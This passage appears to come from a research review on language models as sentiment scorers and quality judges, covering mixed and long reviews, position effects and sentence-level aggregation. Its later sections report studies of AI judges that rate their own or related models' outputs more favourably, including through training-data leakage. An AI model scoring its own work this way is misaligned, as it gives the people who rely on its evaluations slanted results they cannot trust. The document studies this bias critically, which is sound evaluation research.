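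The positive label came automatically from the critic's verdict on the film, which Rotten Tomatoes marks as "fresh" or "rotten". Tichý and colleagues describe the label as a human annotator's judgment of the extract, but nobody had judged the extract on its own. A critic can find a film forgettable and still recommend it, so GLM-5.1 may have interpreted the three adjectives as most people would and been marked wrong because the extract didn't include the critic's verdict.

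Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?*, used readers' judgments instead. At least three people had rated each extract on a 25-point scale, and the researchers converted the averages to a 0-to-1 scale. They counted scores up to 0.4 as negative and those above 0.6 as positive, then asked GPT-4o to classify about 150,000 extracts as positive, neutral or negative.

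GPT-4o's label matched the readers' on 83% of the negative extracts, 68% of the neutral ones and 64% of the positive ones. Adding up the published counts shows that its label was less favourable than the readers' in 74% of all disagreements. In the 2,735 cases where one label was positive and the other negative, the positive label came from the readers 92% of the time.

The researchers then read 457 of these opposite judgments and sorted them by cause. Some extracts did combine opposing judgments, such as "an undeniably worthy and devastating experience". These contradictions accounted for 72 of the 457 cases. In other cases, the text only looked mixed:

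- Some negative words described the film's subject, not its quality. Readers gave 0.80 to "Delivers a powerful commentary on how governments lie", and GPT-4o called it negative.
- Some unpleasant feelings were a compliment. One reviewer found the ending so terrifying that they decided to sleep with a light on. Readers gave this 0.81, and GPT-4o again said negative.
- Some praise was for something else. "The video game is a lot more fun than the film" got 0.36 from readers, while GPT-4o called it positive.

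A scorer that only weighs positive words against negative ones would get all three wrong. A scorer has to work out what the praise and the criticism are each about before weighing them against each other.

The researchers also judged the disagreements themselves. They sided with GPT-4o 71% of the time when it was positive and the readers were negative, but only 18% of the time when it was negative and the readers were positive. This gap is weak evidence that GPT-4o is too harsh, because the two groups weren't comparable. It is easier to overrule readers who were nearly neutral than readers who were enthusiastic, and the researchers kept only the positive extracts with reader scores of at least 0.80, while the negative ones included many borderline cases with scores between 0.37 and 0.41.

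### How mixed reviews can score both too high and too low

These studies mostly found that models were too harsh on mixed text. However, the "Flexible" review from the synthetic product reviews received a score of 0.85, above its target of 0.60. The findings are compatible because each study's target weights praise and criticism differently.

A fan who gave the game an 8 praised an exciting win and then described a very unpleasant encounter with a vendor. GPT-4.1 predicted a 4. The target was the fan's own rating, and the fan gave more weight to the win than to the vendor. The target for the "Flexible" review was chosen before GPT-4o-mini wrote the text. That review has only one mild complaint, so it is arguably more positive than 0.60. A scorer with one fixed rule could therefore score the fan's text too low and the synthetic review too high, just as 0.60 was both too low and too high for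 the blender.

The direction of errors also depends on where the targets fall on the scale. Half of the baseball fans gave a 9 or a 10, so when a satisfied fan mentions a problem, the model's score can miss the rating almost only by being too low. For a synthetic review with a target of 0.60, the score can be well above or well below the target.

The same scorer could also make both errors on the same set of texts. Suppose a model classifies a mixed review as positive or negative overall, then gives it a score typical of that class, such as 0.85 or 0.25. Scores for reviews with a target of 0.55 would then be off by +0.30 or −0.30. If the model chose each class equally often, the average signed error would be zero, even though every score was far off. GPT-4o-mini's scores for the synthetic reviews did cluster near the ends of the scale, but nobody has tested whether it scores mixed reviews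 this way. A histogram of the scores for mixed reviews would show the two clusters, which the average would hide.

### Whether the missing weights are in the text

*The signal is the ceiling* attributes most of the remaining error in the baseball predictions to missing information. It argues that no prompt or model can recover the rating from a comment, because the comment records what the fan noticed but not how much each thing mattered.

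Some comments clearly don't show how the writer weighed the good against the bad. One fan who gave a 9 wrote almost entirely about a single bad incident, and GPT-4.1 predicted a 2. Nothing in such a comment shows that the fan otherwise had a good day. Other comments show the weighting at least partly. In the blender review, "I'd still buy it again" shows that the problem with the soup mattered less to the customer than the blender's good points did.

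Missing information also can't explain why the predictions were too low on average. The fans whose comments GPT-4.1 scored as 6 gave an average rating of 7.4. Predicting 7 for all of them would have cut the average underestimate from 1.4 points to 0.4, even if some scatter is unavoidable because nobody could tell from the comments who gave a 5 and who gave a 9.

A similar shift, of 0.7 to 2.2 points, appears at every predicted rating from 4 to 8. It reflects how baseball fans in general convert an experience into a rating, which a model could learn from a sample of rated comments. Neither prompt included any examples, so the study doesn't rule out correcting the shift with better prompting.

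The scatter is harder to explain. The paper suggests that the limit lies in the text, because all four set-ups failed at the same ratings and their predictions were within one point of one another for 94% of comments. But all three models come from OpenAI and could make the same errors, and the two prompts were similar. Their agreement therefore doesn't show whether the comments lack the necessary information or the models all misread it.

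Another result gives the authors some support. Fans had also rated seven parts of the visit, including parking, food and staff. If GPT-4.1 had overreacted to complaints about parking, its predictions should have been furthest below the ratings of fans who rated parking badly. The correlation between the prediction error and each of the seven ratings was at most 0.05 in absolute value. This is evidence against an overreaction to any one topic, but weaker evidence against an overreaction to complaints in general, because a fan can rate the parking badly without mentioning it in the comment.

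Human readers would provide a better test. Winter and colleagues found that people and GPT-4 tended to misjudge the same product reviews, which suggests that some of the information is missing from the text. For the baseball comments, readers could see a sample of rated comments and then guess the ratings of mixed ones. If they did no better than a model given the same sample, the text probably doesn't show how much weight each writer gave to the praise and the criticism. Another test, proposed in the baseball study, is to rewrite comments to make the complaints more or less prominent and check how the predictions change.

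When a mixed review doesn't show how much each point matters to the reviewer, their other reviews may. Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, tested eight models on three datasets and found that showing a model a user's own reviews made it significantly better at predicting that user's ratings. Reviews of specific items helped more than general statements of the user's preferences. The models predicted ratings rather than scoring the text of a given review, but the same approach might help with mixed reviews. For example, if a customer has given high ratings despite slow delivery but low ratings for poor build quality, a model could give build quality more weight when scoring that customer's next review.

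## Why long texts are harder to score

Long reviews usually contain more opinions than short ones, so a scorer has more praise and criticism to weigh. The sentence that determines the overall sentiment may come early or late, and some passages may be about something other than the product. The scorer also may not use all of the text.

Here is an invented review:

> I'd recommend this tent. It went up in ten minutes and kept us dry through a storm. The zip on the inner door jams.

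Each possible cause predicts a different result when someone edits the review:

| Possible cause | Edit | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| More opinions to combine | Add opinions on the pegs, the bag and the price | Larger errors, and more disagreement among human readers too |
| Position of the decisive sentence | Move the recommendation to the end | A different score for the same words |
| Passages about something else | Add a complaint about the campsite | A lower score |
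| Unused text | Change the recommendation to "I'd send this tent back" | The same score, if the scorer isn't using that sentence |

Position effects are easy to confuse with unused text. A scorer may give an early verdict too little weight, or it may not use the verdict at all. Reversing the verdict distinguishes the two, because the score changes only if the scorer used the verdict.

Sometimes the software around the model cuts off the end of a long text. In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026), the program passed only the first 2,000 characters of each text to a sentiment classifier, which processed at most 512 tokens, so it would have missed a verdict in the last paragraph of a long text.

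There is little direct evidence about single long reviews beyond GPT-4o-mini's apparent trouble with a few of the synthetic reviews described earlier. Most of the controlled experiments below involve other tasks or many short texts at once.

### Longer sentences are more often mixed

In *Mixed Feelings* (2025), Rønningstad, Storset and colleagues report the average length of Norwegian sentences that people had labelled for sentiment. The sentences come from patient comments in surveys about family doctors and psychiatric care, and from reviews by professional critics. Lengths are in tokens, which here are roughly words.

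| | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient comments | 12.5 | 17.0 | 10.8 | 22.3 |
| Professional reviews | 18.6 | 18.2 | 13.8 | 25.9 |

In the patient comments, mixed sentences were 31% longer than negative ones and 78% longer than positive ones. In the reviews, they were 43% and 40% longer, respectively. This is unsurprising, because a mixed sentence has to express at least two opinions. Whole reviews probably follow the same pattern, since a longer review has more room for both praise and complaints.

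If a scorer does worse on long reviews than on short ones, the cause may be the mixture of praise and criticism in long reviews. The patients' negative sentences were also longer than their positive ones, so sorting their comments by length partly sorts them by satisfaction. A scorer that scores unhappy patients' comments too low would then seem to do worse on long comments.

Finding no difference between short and long texts is equally hard to interpret. *Using Contextually Aligned Online Reviews to Measure LLMs' Performance Disparities* (2025) compared a language model's sentiment labels on short and long reviews. Overall performance was fairly stable, but performance on individual labels varied with length, especially for negative sentiment in the shorter texts. Long reviews may contain more contradictions but also more evidence, and their effects could cancel out.

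### Two thousand snippets in one prompt

A company that wants to know what its customers think may paste hundreds of reviews into a single prompt. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados tested 15 models on an extreme version of this in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (October 2026). Each prompt contained 2,000 short items, and the model had to say which of two labels applied to more of them. In the sentiment task, the items were snippets from film reviews, such as "understated piece of filmmaking", and the labels were positive and negative. The other four tasks included deciding whether "java" meant the island or the programming language.

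In every prompt, 1,100 items had one label and 900 had the other. The researchers kept only items that two of the models had classified correctly when given them one at a time, so each item was easy. They calculated that a model would pick the wrong majority about once in a billion attempts if it classified each item with 90% accuracy, made independent errors and counted correctly.

The researchers then arranged the same items in seven orders. Models usually did best when all the majority items came first, and worse when those items came in the middle or at the end. Across the five tasks together, the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst order ranged from 40 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to about 90 for Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 4 26B. (MiniMax M2.7 had an even larger gap, but only about 5% of its answers were usable.)

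These gaps are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best and worst orders after seeing the results. Each fixed order had 30 runs per model, so for a model that is right about 80% of the time, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 20 points between the best and worst of seven orders. That accounts for perhaps half of Gemini's gap but only a small part of the largest gaps.

A plausible explanation is that the model doesn't use all of the text. The researchers read 222 traces of written reasoning that led to wrong answers. In 72% of them, the model mostly worked through consecutive items from the beginning and typically stopped within the first 200. A model that stops there will answer correctly if the majority items come first, but not if they come last. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer, but here it is consistent with the errors.

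Instructing models to process every item did not consistently help. Giving Qwen3.6-35B-A3B more room to reason, by raising its output limit from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, reduced unusable answers from 34% to 1%, but the gap between its best and worst orders was still 50 points.

Order effects also appeared with only 100 items, which is closer to the number of sentences in a long review. But the sentences in a review refer to one another, and scoring a review doesn't require an exact count. The study shows that models can skip much of a long input without warning, but it doesn't show how often they do this with a single review.

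### The number of items and the number of words

In an earlier paper, *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), the same three researchers tried to separate the effect of the number of items from the effect of text length. They gave 16 models sets of 2 to 2,000 items and asked for exact totals, such as the number of positive film reviews. Every model got noticeably worse above 200 items, and none was right more than 20% of the time at 2,000.

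They then padded each item with seven copies of a short passage beginning "The grass is green. The sky is blue." This raised the average item length from about 136 to 326 tokens. For the same number of items, success rates stayed broadly similar, wherever they put the padding within each item.

Success had a rank correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with the total length. With the number of items held fixed, the correlation with length was between −0.05 and +0.12, too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that adding items to combine lowers success more than adding words does.

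The padding was unusually easy to ignore, however, because it was repetitive, expressed no opinion, and sat between markers labeling it irrelevant. In a real tent review, a complaint about the campsite looks much more like a complaint about the tent. The results also pool several tasks and count each total as right or wrong, so they can't show a small shift in a sentiment score.

Randomly reshuffling the items had little effect in this earlier study. That is compatible with the October results, because a random shuffle gives every part of the list roughly the same mix of labels, so a model that uses only the first 200 items still gets a representative sample.

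Models can also largely agree on how to rank single texts far longer than a review. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from different developers score the sentiment of executives' answers in 1,946 earnings calls. The answers averaged about 3,900 words per call, yet the rank correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.85. The models agreed less on the scores themselves, and the standard deviation of the seven scores for one call was, on average, about half the standard deviation of all scores.

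The seven models agreed on the ranking, so their scores for long texts are unlikely to be just noise. But they may not have used the whole text, since they would also agree if they all relied on the opening answers.

### Whether the first or the last words count more

Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, described imaginary job candidates with three positive and three negative adjectives, then reversed the order of the two groups and changed nothing else. Three models rated each description separately, from 1 (don't interview) to 5 (interview). The table shows the results for 200 pairs.

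| | Same rating | Higher with praise last | Higher with praise first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 23% | 9.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.5% | 17.5% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39.5% | 59% | 1.5% |

All three models favoured the description that ended well, although GPT-4o and Claude usually gave both versions the same rating. A five-point scale may also hide smaller differences. When GPT-4o had to choose between the two descriptions side by side, it instead picked the one that began with praise 65.5% of the time. Hämäläinen ran these tests in January 2025, so the percentages are old, but the reversal shows that a position effect can depend on how the user asks the question.

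More recently, Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, found that a small version of Google's Gemma 4 favoured the first of two short documents. The documents recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall". She swapped the order of the documents and, separately, which word each one recommended, so that any bias toward a particular word cancelled out. The model favoured the first document under all ten wordings she tried.

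The size of the advantage depended on the wording. Moving a word from the second document to the first multiplied the odds of the model choosing it by between 1.4 and 5.9, about a fivefold difference on her logarithmic scale. A test of one sentence in one review could therefore misjudge the size of the advantage even if it got the direction right.

Position effects also differ between models. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026), models scored the similarity of two documents that differed by one sentence. GPT-4o's scores differed by up to 16.5 points depending on whether the changed sentence came first or last, and even another GPT model showed a different pattern. None of these experiments measured sentiment in reviews, and together they don't support a general rule that the beginning or the end counts most.

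### A test that would isolate length

A direct test would start with short reviews that have a clear verdict, such as the tent review. The researcher would pad each one with neutral facts about the product ("The bag is green. There are two doors.") until it was perhaps twenty times as long. Each length would then have two versions, one with the verdict as the first sentence and one with it as the last. The model would score all four versions in separate prompts, several times each. These results are invented:

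| | Verdict first | Verdict last |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Padded | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Padding lowers the score by 0.12 when the verdict comes first, but by only 0.01 when it comes last. So length alone has little effect on the score here, but an early verdict loses influence as the text grows. If both padded scores had fallen to 0.62, the probable explanation would have been that the neutral sentences themselves pulled the score towards the middle.

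Reversing the verdict in the padded review would then show whether the model uses it at all. Replacing some neutral facts with complaints about the campsite would test whether irrelevant opinions affect the score. Adding new opinions about the tent would test how hard it is for the model to combine opinions, but it would also change the correct score, so people would have to rate the new versions.

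People should also rate the neutral versions. Readers may find a line of praise less enthusiastic among forty lines of specifications than on its own, and they may find a verdict more considered when it comes at the end. The error due to length is the change in the model's score minus the change in the readers' ratings. Fitch's results suggest using many reviews and several wordings of each verdict.

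### Scoring the whole text or its parts

To make sure that a model sees every part of a long text, a user can score the parts separately and combine the results. This loses little information when the text is a set of independent reviews. The user can score each review in its own prompt and average the scores with an ordinary program, which removes any effect of the reviews' order.

Splitting a single review into sentences loses more information. *Using Sentiment Analysis to Investigate Peer Feedback* (2025) describes a typical method, in which a classifier scores each sentence −1, 0 or 1 and a program averages the scores. A review with two positive sentences, one neutral and one negative scores (1 + 1 + 0 − 1) / 4 = 0.25. A sentence calling a tent "fine" counts as much as one calling it "superb", and a complaint about a jammed zip counts as much as one about flooding. When the researchers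 labelled sentences themselves to check the classifier, they marked those containing both praise and criticism as neutral, so some mixed sentiment disappeared before any averaging.

Length also affects this kind of average. Adding four neutral sentences to the same review halves its score to 0.125, although the customer's opinion hasn't changed. Leaving out irrelevant passages partly fixes this. *Reading Copom's Tone* (2026), which scores statements by the committee that sets Brazil's interest rates, excludes the 6.5% of segments that were out of context, but another 42% were neutral.

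Splitting also breaks the links between sentences. Another invented review reads, "The first tent leaked. The shop replaced it the next day. The new one has survived two storms." Scored separately, the sentences might get 0.10, 0.75 and 0.85, for an average of 0.57. A reader of the whole review would probably give it a higher score, because the replacement solved the problem.

*Count Evidence, Not Sentences* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 8,358 social media posts in Chinese and English. Five models chose which of two opposing positions each post took on subjects such as economic policy. The task differs from sentiment scoring but poses a similar problem, because the posts often contain a few decisive sentences among background and quotations. The table shows accuracy for four of the models on two groups of English posts.

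| | Society: whole post | Society: majority of sentences | Society: weighted sentences | Economy: whole post | Economy: majority of sentences | Economy: weighted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.5% | 49.7% | 79.6% | 47.2% | 50.5% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.8% | 60.2% | 80.5% | 41.1% | 47.8% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 56.2% | 56.2% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.2% | 77.2% | 83.9% | 49.5% | 57.7% | 58.8% |

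Giving every sentence an equal vote was sometimes better than reading the whole post and sometimes much worse. The weighted method, which the researchers propose, gives uncertain sentences very little influence. If the model assigns a sentence the probability *p* of supporting a position, the sentence contributes

*w* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *w* = 1 − *H*(*p*) / ln 2

and *H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) measures the uncertainty. The weight *w* is 0 when *p* is 0.50 and approaches 1 as the model becomes certain.

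Suppose five vague sentences each have a 0.60 probability of supporting a position, and one clear sentence has a probability of 0.05. A majority vote favours the position by five to one, and the average probability, 0.51, also slightly favours it. With the weights, each vague sentence contributes 0.01 and the clear one contributes −2.10, so the overall result is against the position.

The weighted method beat the best alternative by an average of 4.5 percentage points across all the tests, with the largest gains on the smaller open models. However, the data may favour this method. While building the collection, the researchers had a language model rewrite ambiguous posts to make their position explicit, which could create the kind of decisive sentence that the method rewards.

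The method also needs further work to produce a graded sentiment score, because its weights reflect how sure the model is of the label, not how strong the opinion is. Ten sentences of mild but unmistakable praise would add up to a more extreme total than a single "best tent I have ever owned".

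## What is known about judges that favour their own model family

Sentiment scores can contain another error when the text was written by a model related to the scorer. Most research on this concerns models that rate quality, called *judges*, which may be asked, for example, which of two answers is more helpful. The next section considers whether the findings also apply to sentiment.

Suppose the judge is GPT-4o. It shows *self-preference* if it rates its own answers higher than equally good answers from unrelated models. It shows *family bias* if it does the same for answers from GPT-4o-mini or another OpenAI model. *Preference leakage* occurs when the judge overrates answers from a model trained on its output because they resemble its own. This can happen even when the models' names don't show any connection. For example, a company might train Mistral 7B, a small model from another developer,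 on answers that GPT-4o wrote.

### Why a high score for one's own work proves little

Suppose a judge gives its own answers 0.80 on average and other models' answers 0.70. If people also rate them 0.80 and 0.70, the judge is simply the better writer. Comparing the judge with people on its own answers alone doesn't settle the matter either. A judge that gives 0.80 where people give 0.70 may be just as lenient towards everyone. An estimate needs all four averages:

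self-preference = (judge − people, on its own answers) − (judge − people, on other answers)

If people rate both groups 0.70 and the judge gives 0.80 and 0.70, the result is 0.10 − 0 = 0.10. If the judge instead gives both groups 0.80, the result is zero.

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, the study of teaching feedback mentioned earlier, made this kind of comparison. OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants wrote feedback on 90 student answers from a programming course. Three researchers scored all 360 pieces of feedback out of 10 without knowing who had written them, and o1 scored them with the same criteria. The researchers' average was 8.50 for o1's feedback and about 7.9 for the assistants', so a higher score for o1's feedback was justified. But o1 scored its own feedback higher than the researchers did and the assistants' feedback lower, which general leniency can't explain.

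A judge that exaggerates every difference could produce the same pattern, because it would score the better group too high and the worse group too low. That is unlikely here, because o1 rated two assistants about equally although people rated them 9.63 and 7.03. A bias toward longer feedback is harder to rule out, because o1's feedback averaged 61 words and that of seven of the nine assistants averaged fewer than 40.

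### A statistical model with nine judges

*Play Favorites* extends the comparison to nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. Each model answered 596 prompts, and all nine then judged the 5,364 answers on criteria such as completeness and factual correctness. Three trained people also rated each answer. The researchers fitted this formula, simplified here by leaving out an adjustment for the criterion:

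judge's score = *a* + *b* × human rating + *γ* × own + *λ* × relative + error

"Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, "Relative" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it, and each is 0 otherwise. Each judge has its own *a*, which accounts for how harsh or lenient it is in general, and its own *b*, which measures how closely its scores follow the human ratings. The self-bias *γ* is the extra score a judge gives its own answer over an unrelated model's answer with the same human rating. The family bias *λ* is the extra score it gives a relative's answer in the same comparison. In the paper's example, *a* is 0, *b* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.25, so the judge gives an answer that people rate 0.5 a score of 0.40 if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

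Self-bias was positive for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and close to zero for Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. It was negative for Llama 3 8B, especially when the model judged whether answers were faithful to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

The positive biases were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, so a bias of that size is about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores this high also leave a judge little room to inflate them, so the bias might be larger on a task with more varied scores.

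Noise in the human ratings is a bigger concern. Chance-corrected agreement between the raters averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. This noise flattens the slope *b*, so the formula adjusts too little for quality. If GPT-4o's answers really are better than average, part of their deserved advantage ends up in *γ*. For a weak model such as Llama 3 8B, *γ* could instead include part of its deserved disadvantage. The researchers acknowledge that noisy ratings could inflate their estimates. They got similar results when they replaced the human ratings with the average scores of judges from other families, which is reassuring unless those judges make the same mistakes as the human raters.

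### Tests with answers that are known to be wrong

Researchers can test for self-preference on tasks whose answers a computer can check, which avoids noisy ratings. In a common test, a judge chooses between its own wrong answer and another model's right one. A judge that chooses its own answer may be favouring its own work, or it may have failed to spot the mistake because it couldn't solve the problem, in which case it could miss the same mistake in any model's answer.

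As a control, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question and checked how often the judge chose it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average 36% chance of being better, 0.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance, 19 points more than it gave other models'.

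Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. This average combines models with a clear bias, including several from the Qwen family, and models with no bias or the opposite bias. For example, GPT-4 chose other models' inferior news summaries more often than its own. The control would be too easy if the third model's wrong answers were less convincing than the judge's, but the results were similar when the comparison included only answers with the same mistake.

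Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 newer judges on deciding whether an answer met each item on a list of requirements. For computer code, the requirements were tests that a program either passes or fails. The researchers measured how often a judge wrongly marked failed tests as passed. They divided this rate for the judge's own code by its average rate for code from unrelated models, so 1 means no self-preference. A second ratio does the same for code from other models in the judge's family. For medical answers, which can't be checked automatically, a majority vote of five models replaced the tests. The table shows six of the judges.

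| Judge | Code: own | Code: relatives | Medical answers: own | Medical answers: relatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 11.91 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.97 | 8.95 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.62 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.12 | 1.06 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less dramatic than it looks, because it comes from dividing by a very small rate. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, so it rarely passed other models' failing code. The mistakes in its own code might also be subtler and harder to catch. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges got them right. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, but it was zero in the easiest one.

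The bias depends on the task as well as the judge. Llama 4 Maverick scored its own code leniently but its own medical answers more harshly than other models' answers. GPT-5 gave its own medical answers about 4.6 extra points out of 100, after adjusting for its general harshness.

Most judges treated answers from their own model family much like their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another study of medical answers, also found a family effect about as large as the effect for a judge's own answers. Family bias therefore doesn't seem to come only from counting a judge's own answers as part of its family's. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) rules out that explanation by design, since its judges never score their own answers.

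### How preferences leak through training data

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. Two of these copies, called students, answered the same test questions, and the two models that had supplied their training data judged which student did better. These are the results for one pair on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 questions:

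| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The *preference leakage score* measures how far each judge's support for its own student exceeds the two judges' average. GPT-4o's student won 45.95% of the time on average, and Gemini's student won 54.05%:

- GPT-4o's student: (55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95 = 19.9%
- Gemini's student: (63.2 − 54.05) / 54.05 = 16.9%

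The score is the average of the two, 18.4%. Both judges compared the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students can't by itself explain why the judges disagree. But the score doesn't show which judge is biased. It would be the same if GPT-4o were fair and Gemini caused the whole disagreement. When three people compared the students on 100 of the questions, the results suggested that Gemini favoured its own student most and Llama favoured its own least.

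Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the generator, the model that wrote the training data. The student was always a Mistral 7B model. The last column shows the average of the scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder questions.

| Relation of the generator to the judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 18.4% | 28.7% | 23.6% |
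| Trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 20.7% | 17.8% | 19.3% |
| Trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 26.3% | 18.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 7.6% | 10.1% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.2% | 3.3% | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model was trained on the judge's answers, and the student was then trained on the Mistral model's answers. The bias hardly weakened over these two rounds of training. For "same series", GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For "different series", the judges were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

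Small differences between the rows mean little, because rewording the judges' instructions raised the Arena-Hard score in the first row from 28.7% to 38.7%. The drop to 8.9% and 2.8% is large enough to take more seriously, but some of it may be because the older models are less consistent judges. Choices closer to chance would also lower the score.

The whole table comes from one pairing, GPT-4o with Gemini. For GPT-4o with Llama, the average score was −0.1%, even though each judge had generated its own student's training data. GPT-4o and Llama may favour similar outputs and so rate each other's students as highly as their own, and the score can't detect a bias that both judges share.

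The leakage depended on the students copying the generator's text. The score was 5.2% when they instead learned from the generator's choices between pairs of answers, and −2.7% when they only saw four of the generator's answers in the prompt.

The judges mostly couldn't tell which answers came from their own students, with accuracy near or below chance. But a small classifier trained for the task told the three students apart 82% of the time, so the answers carried traces of their origin. Li and colleagues then had another model rewrite the answers to remove one kind of trace at a time. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing distinctive style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. Changing individual words had a smaller effect.

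### Whether judges favour text they find familiar

Judges usually aren't told who wrote an answer, so a bias towards their own work has to come from something in the text. One proposed mechanism is familiarity, meaning that a judge favours text it finds probable. The usual measure is *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and *pᵢ* is the probability the judge assigns to token *i*, given the text before it. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every probability is 0.1.

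The best-known evidence comes from *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025; first appeared in 2024), which used conversations where people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges tested. For three of the others the difference was negative, meaning they agreed with people less often when people preferred the judge's own answer.

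This measure can find bias where there is none. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so a large share of the remaining 12% may be close calls or human mistakes. Suppose a judge's own answer really is better in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and people and the judge each pick the better answer 90% of the time, independently and without bias.

| | Pairs | Judge agrees | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
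| People prefer the judge's answer | 860 | 770 | 0.90 |
| People prefer the other answer | 140 | 50 | 0.36 |

The difference is 0.54, about the same as GPT-4's, although this judge has no self-preference. People picked the worse answer in 95 of the 140 pairs in the second row, and the judge was usually right to disagree with them.

The perplexity results don't depend on this measure. Wataoka and colleagues compared how strongly judges and people favoured the answer with lower perplexity. Four of the six judges they could test favoured it more strongly than people did, and for these four the tendency was about the same whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own. For all six, the judge's own answers were more predictable to it (lower in perplexity), on average, than other models' answers. Self-preference could therefore be a by-product of favouring predictable text, and a related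 model's text would benefit too if it is similarly predictable to the judge.

This evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't vary perplexity while holding quality constant. They also couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge whose apparent bias most needed explaining.

Pombal and colleagues later tested the idea on nine judges with public weights. They sorted all the answers by how familiar they were to each judge and looked at the most familiar quarter. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the self-preference ratio in that quarter should have been about 1. It was 1.48 for code and 1.03 for medical answers. The medical result only weakly supports the familiarity explanation, because most of these judges showed little self-preference on medical answers to begin with. The code result suggests that something else matters too, although a judge's own code may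 still be the most familiar part of that quarter.

Whether the judge recognised its own work made a bigger difference. The ratio was 1.88 for code that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for its own code that it failed to identify. Recognition can't be necessary for every related bias, since Li and colleagues' judges favoured students they couldn't identify. Recognition may also depend on the same stylistic features that make a text familiar, which perplexity may capture poorly.

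If style causes self-preference, the preference should disappear without it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges score selections instead of generated prose, which leaves little style to recognise. When the judges didn't know which model had made each selection, self-preference disappeared and they were slightly biased against their own selections. When labels were added, judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them.

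Telling judges which model wrote a text doesn't always strengthen self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, where judges ranked full medical answers, it weakened self-preference by about 8%. Hiding the models' names would therefore have done almost nothing to protect that evaluation from this bias.

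## How a shared reading of the scale can hide errors in sentiment scores

A judge that favours its own answers gives them higher quality scores, because a high score is praise for the answer. A sentiment score only describes what a text expresses. A score of 0.05 for the review "The worst kettle I have ever bought" doesn't mean the review is badly written, so a model that favoured its own writing would have no reason to raise the score.

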